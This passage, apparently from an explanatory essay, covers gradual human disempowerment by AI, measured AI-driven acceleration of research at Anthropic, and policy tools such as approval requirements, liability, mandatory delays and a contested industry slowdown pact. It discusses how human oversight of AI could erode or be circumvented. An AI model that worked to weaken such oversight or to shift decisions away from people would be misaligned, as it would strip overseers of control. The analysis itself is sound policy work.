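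### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system seeks power and each one does what its owner asks.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions need them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and for over a century about 60 per cent of national output has gone to pay for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI systems did the work, wages would shrink and companies would have less reason to serve ordinary customers.

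Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even dictators a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and can therefore listen less to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would need its citizens even less, and its police would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

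Culture has depended on people too, because an ideology that destroyed its followers had nobody left to spread it. AI systems that write for one another could keep spreading such an ideology. People might still create more than ever but have less influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art reaches a wider audience than before while their cultures remain marginal in the states where they live.

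In the milder outcome they describe, people grow richer while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Machines have replaced human labour for two centuries, and people have generally prospered. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this was possible because earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and people moved to other work, whereas AI could learn the new work as well. Rising wages would not rule this out, since in a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. But the argument requires AI to replace people in nearly all useful work, including physical work, because people who can still do something essential can still bargain.

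Another objection is that people would notice the problem and use one institution to correct another, for instance by having the state regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies also influence the state, as when the tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both law and public opinion. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state pays an income to people who have lost their jobs, they depend on the state for money, while the state no longer needs their taxes.

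People might also keep their influence by owning the AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues accept that owners could stay wealthy, but cite the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison only partly fits, because the aristocrats lost power to other people and many of them remained rich.

Political rights can outlast the usefulness that helped people win them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Both examples suggest that strong institutions can protect people who are no longer needed, if those institutions are already in place. Still, pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway still needs its workforce.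 No society has managed without human labour, so nobody has been able to test the argument directly.

### Delegation inside AI companies

AI companies have delegated more to AI than almost anyone else. According to figures Anthropic released in September, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. Vonk (2026) mentions an eightfold increase in the company's code in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*. Research has not necessarily sped up as much, because programming is only part of researchers' work.

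To measure the overall effect, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

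The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

Researchers must be working much more than twice as fast if AI is doubling the rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who now works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates the difference in three steps:

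1. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must do the square of that, or four to nine times as much work.
3. Researchers use up the easy discoveries first, so by now the figure may be about ten.

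Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. Cotra's figure depends heavily on the second step. If researchers' work mattered twice as much as experiments, tripling the pace of discovery would take about five times as much work instead of nine. A tenfold gain would also require AI to speed up at least 90 per cent of what researchers do, including reading and planning as well as programming.

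If these estimates are right, a safety committee that meets every four weeks has to consider about as much progress each time as used to take eight weeks. To check how that progress was made, the committee would have to review 40 weeks' worth of research work. Unless its members have tools as fast as the researchers', they are in much the same position as Aguirre's slow chief executive.

Regulators who see only released products may be late to notice that AI progress is accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

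Companies can also be slow to recognise that they have reached their own limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet another threshold in its safety policy, for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

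### The case for lasting human control

People already own software that far outperforms them, and it hasn't made them powerless. The law can also require a person even where a machine does most of the work. American airliners must carry at least two pilots, although the autopilot flies most of the route. The rule applies to every airline, so none can undercut the others by flying with one pilot. But a second pilot costs each passenger little and doesn't make the flight any longer. A rule that adds five minutes to a task a machine finishes in 36 seconds would face much stronger opposition.

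Liability can make keeping approval more profitable than dropping it. Suppose a company in the earlier example expects to pay £5 million in damages if it drops approval. Keeping approval would then earn it £10 million rather than £9 million if its rival also keeps it, and £4 million rather than £2 million if its rival doesn't. If injured customers win only one case in four, damages have to be £20 million to have the same effect. Liability works only if a court can trace the harm to the company and the company can pay, so it offers little protection against a disaster that would bankrupt those responsible.

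People who delegate a task can keep control of the goal, as long as they can judge the results and take the work back. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this control would remain real. A politician might still decide which laws to pass, but ask an AI system which ones are needed, how to word them and what the existing law says. The politician could refuse the advice but would have little basis for refusing. Institutions could test for this dependence by asking a competing system the same questions, or by occasionally doing the work without AI.

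### Rules that impose delay

Governments could also slow the machines down to a pace that people can follow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates how faster events affect decisions by compressing everything that happened from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. If technology sped up tenfold and people didn't, it would be as if technology kept its usual pace and people were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

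Mandatory delays already work in other fields. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it. They can't easily hide a merger, their competitors face the same wait, and officials use the time to look for problems. A waiting period before the release of a new AI model could meet the same conditions. A waiting period before a company uses a model internally would be harder to enforce, because outsiders may not know the model exists. Either delay would achieve little unless reviewers had enough staff and access to find problems.

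Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would slow an agent less at first. If 0.8 per cent of an agent's actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its customers, and the agent takes ten seconds per action but waits five minutes for each approval, the approvals add an average of 2.4 seconds per action, or 24 per cent. But if the agent becomes ten times faster, the same rule makes it take more than three times as long as it would without approvals. Lawmakers would then face pressure to weaken the rule even though the actions were no less dangerous. The rule would also have to cover series of reversible steps that together do permanent harm. It would be easiest to enforce at a chokepoint such as a bank.

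Kulveit and colleagues support mandatory human oversight for critical decisions but expect it to be mostly a stopgap. The more burdensome a rule is, the harder companies will try to get round it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't. A stopgap can still be valuable if people use the time to develop better ways of checking AI.

### The dispute over a joint slowdown

Rivals could avoid this problem by agreeing to slow down together. Amodei (2026) proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, arguing that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed. Vonk notes that Anthropic committed only to the first of the plan's three steps, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two were requests to the rest of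 the industry.

Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that this would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but competition makes that the hardest choice to sustain.

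Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one, and the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement that slows every company down also protects the one that is ahead.

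Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

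Sharing test results is probably easier to defend than agreeing on a pace. One of the Chamber's experts cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

Even a legal agreement would hold only if each company could tell whether the others were keeping to it. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outside evaluators could check this, but companies might resist because the evidence could help other developers move faster, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting it. An evaluator could avoid this problem by telling rivals only whether a company had stayed within the agreed limit, but the rivals would then have to trust the evaluator.

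A government could impose the same slowdown by law without breaking antitrust rules, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation. But an American law might not bind developers in China, and the Trump administration wants American companies to stay ahead of them. If a foreign rival is six months behind and keeps its pace while American companies halve theirs, it will catch up in a year.
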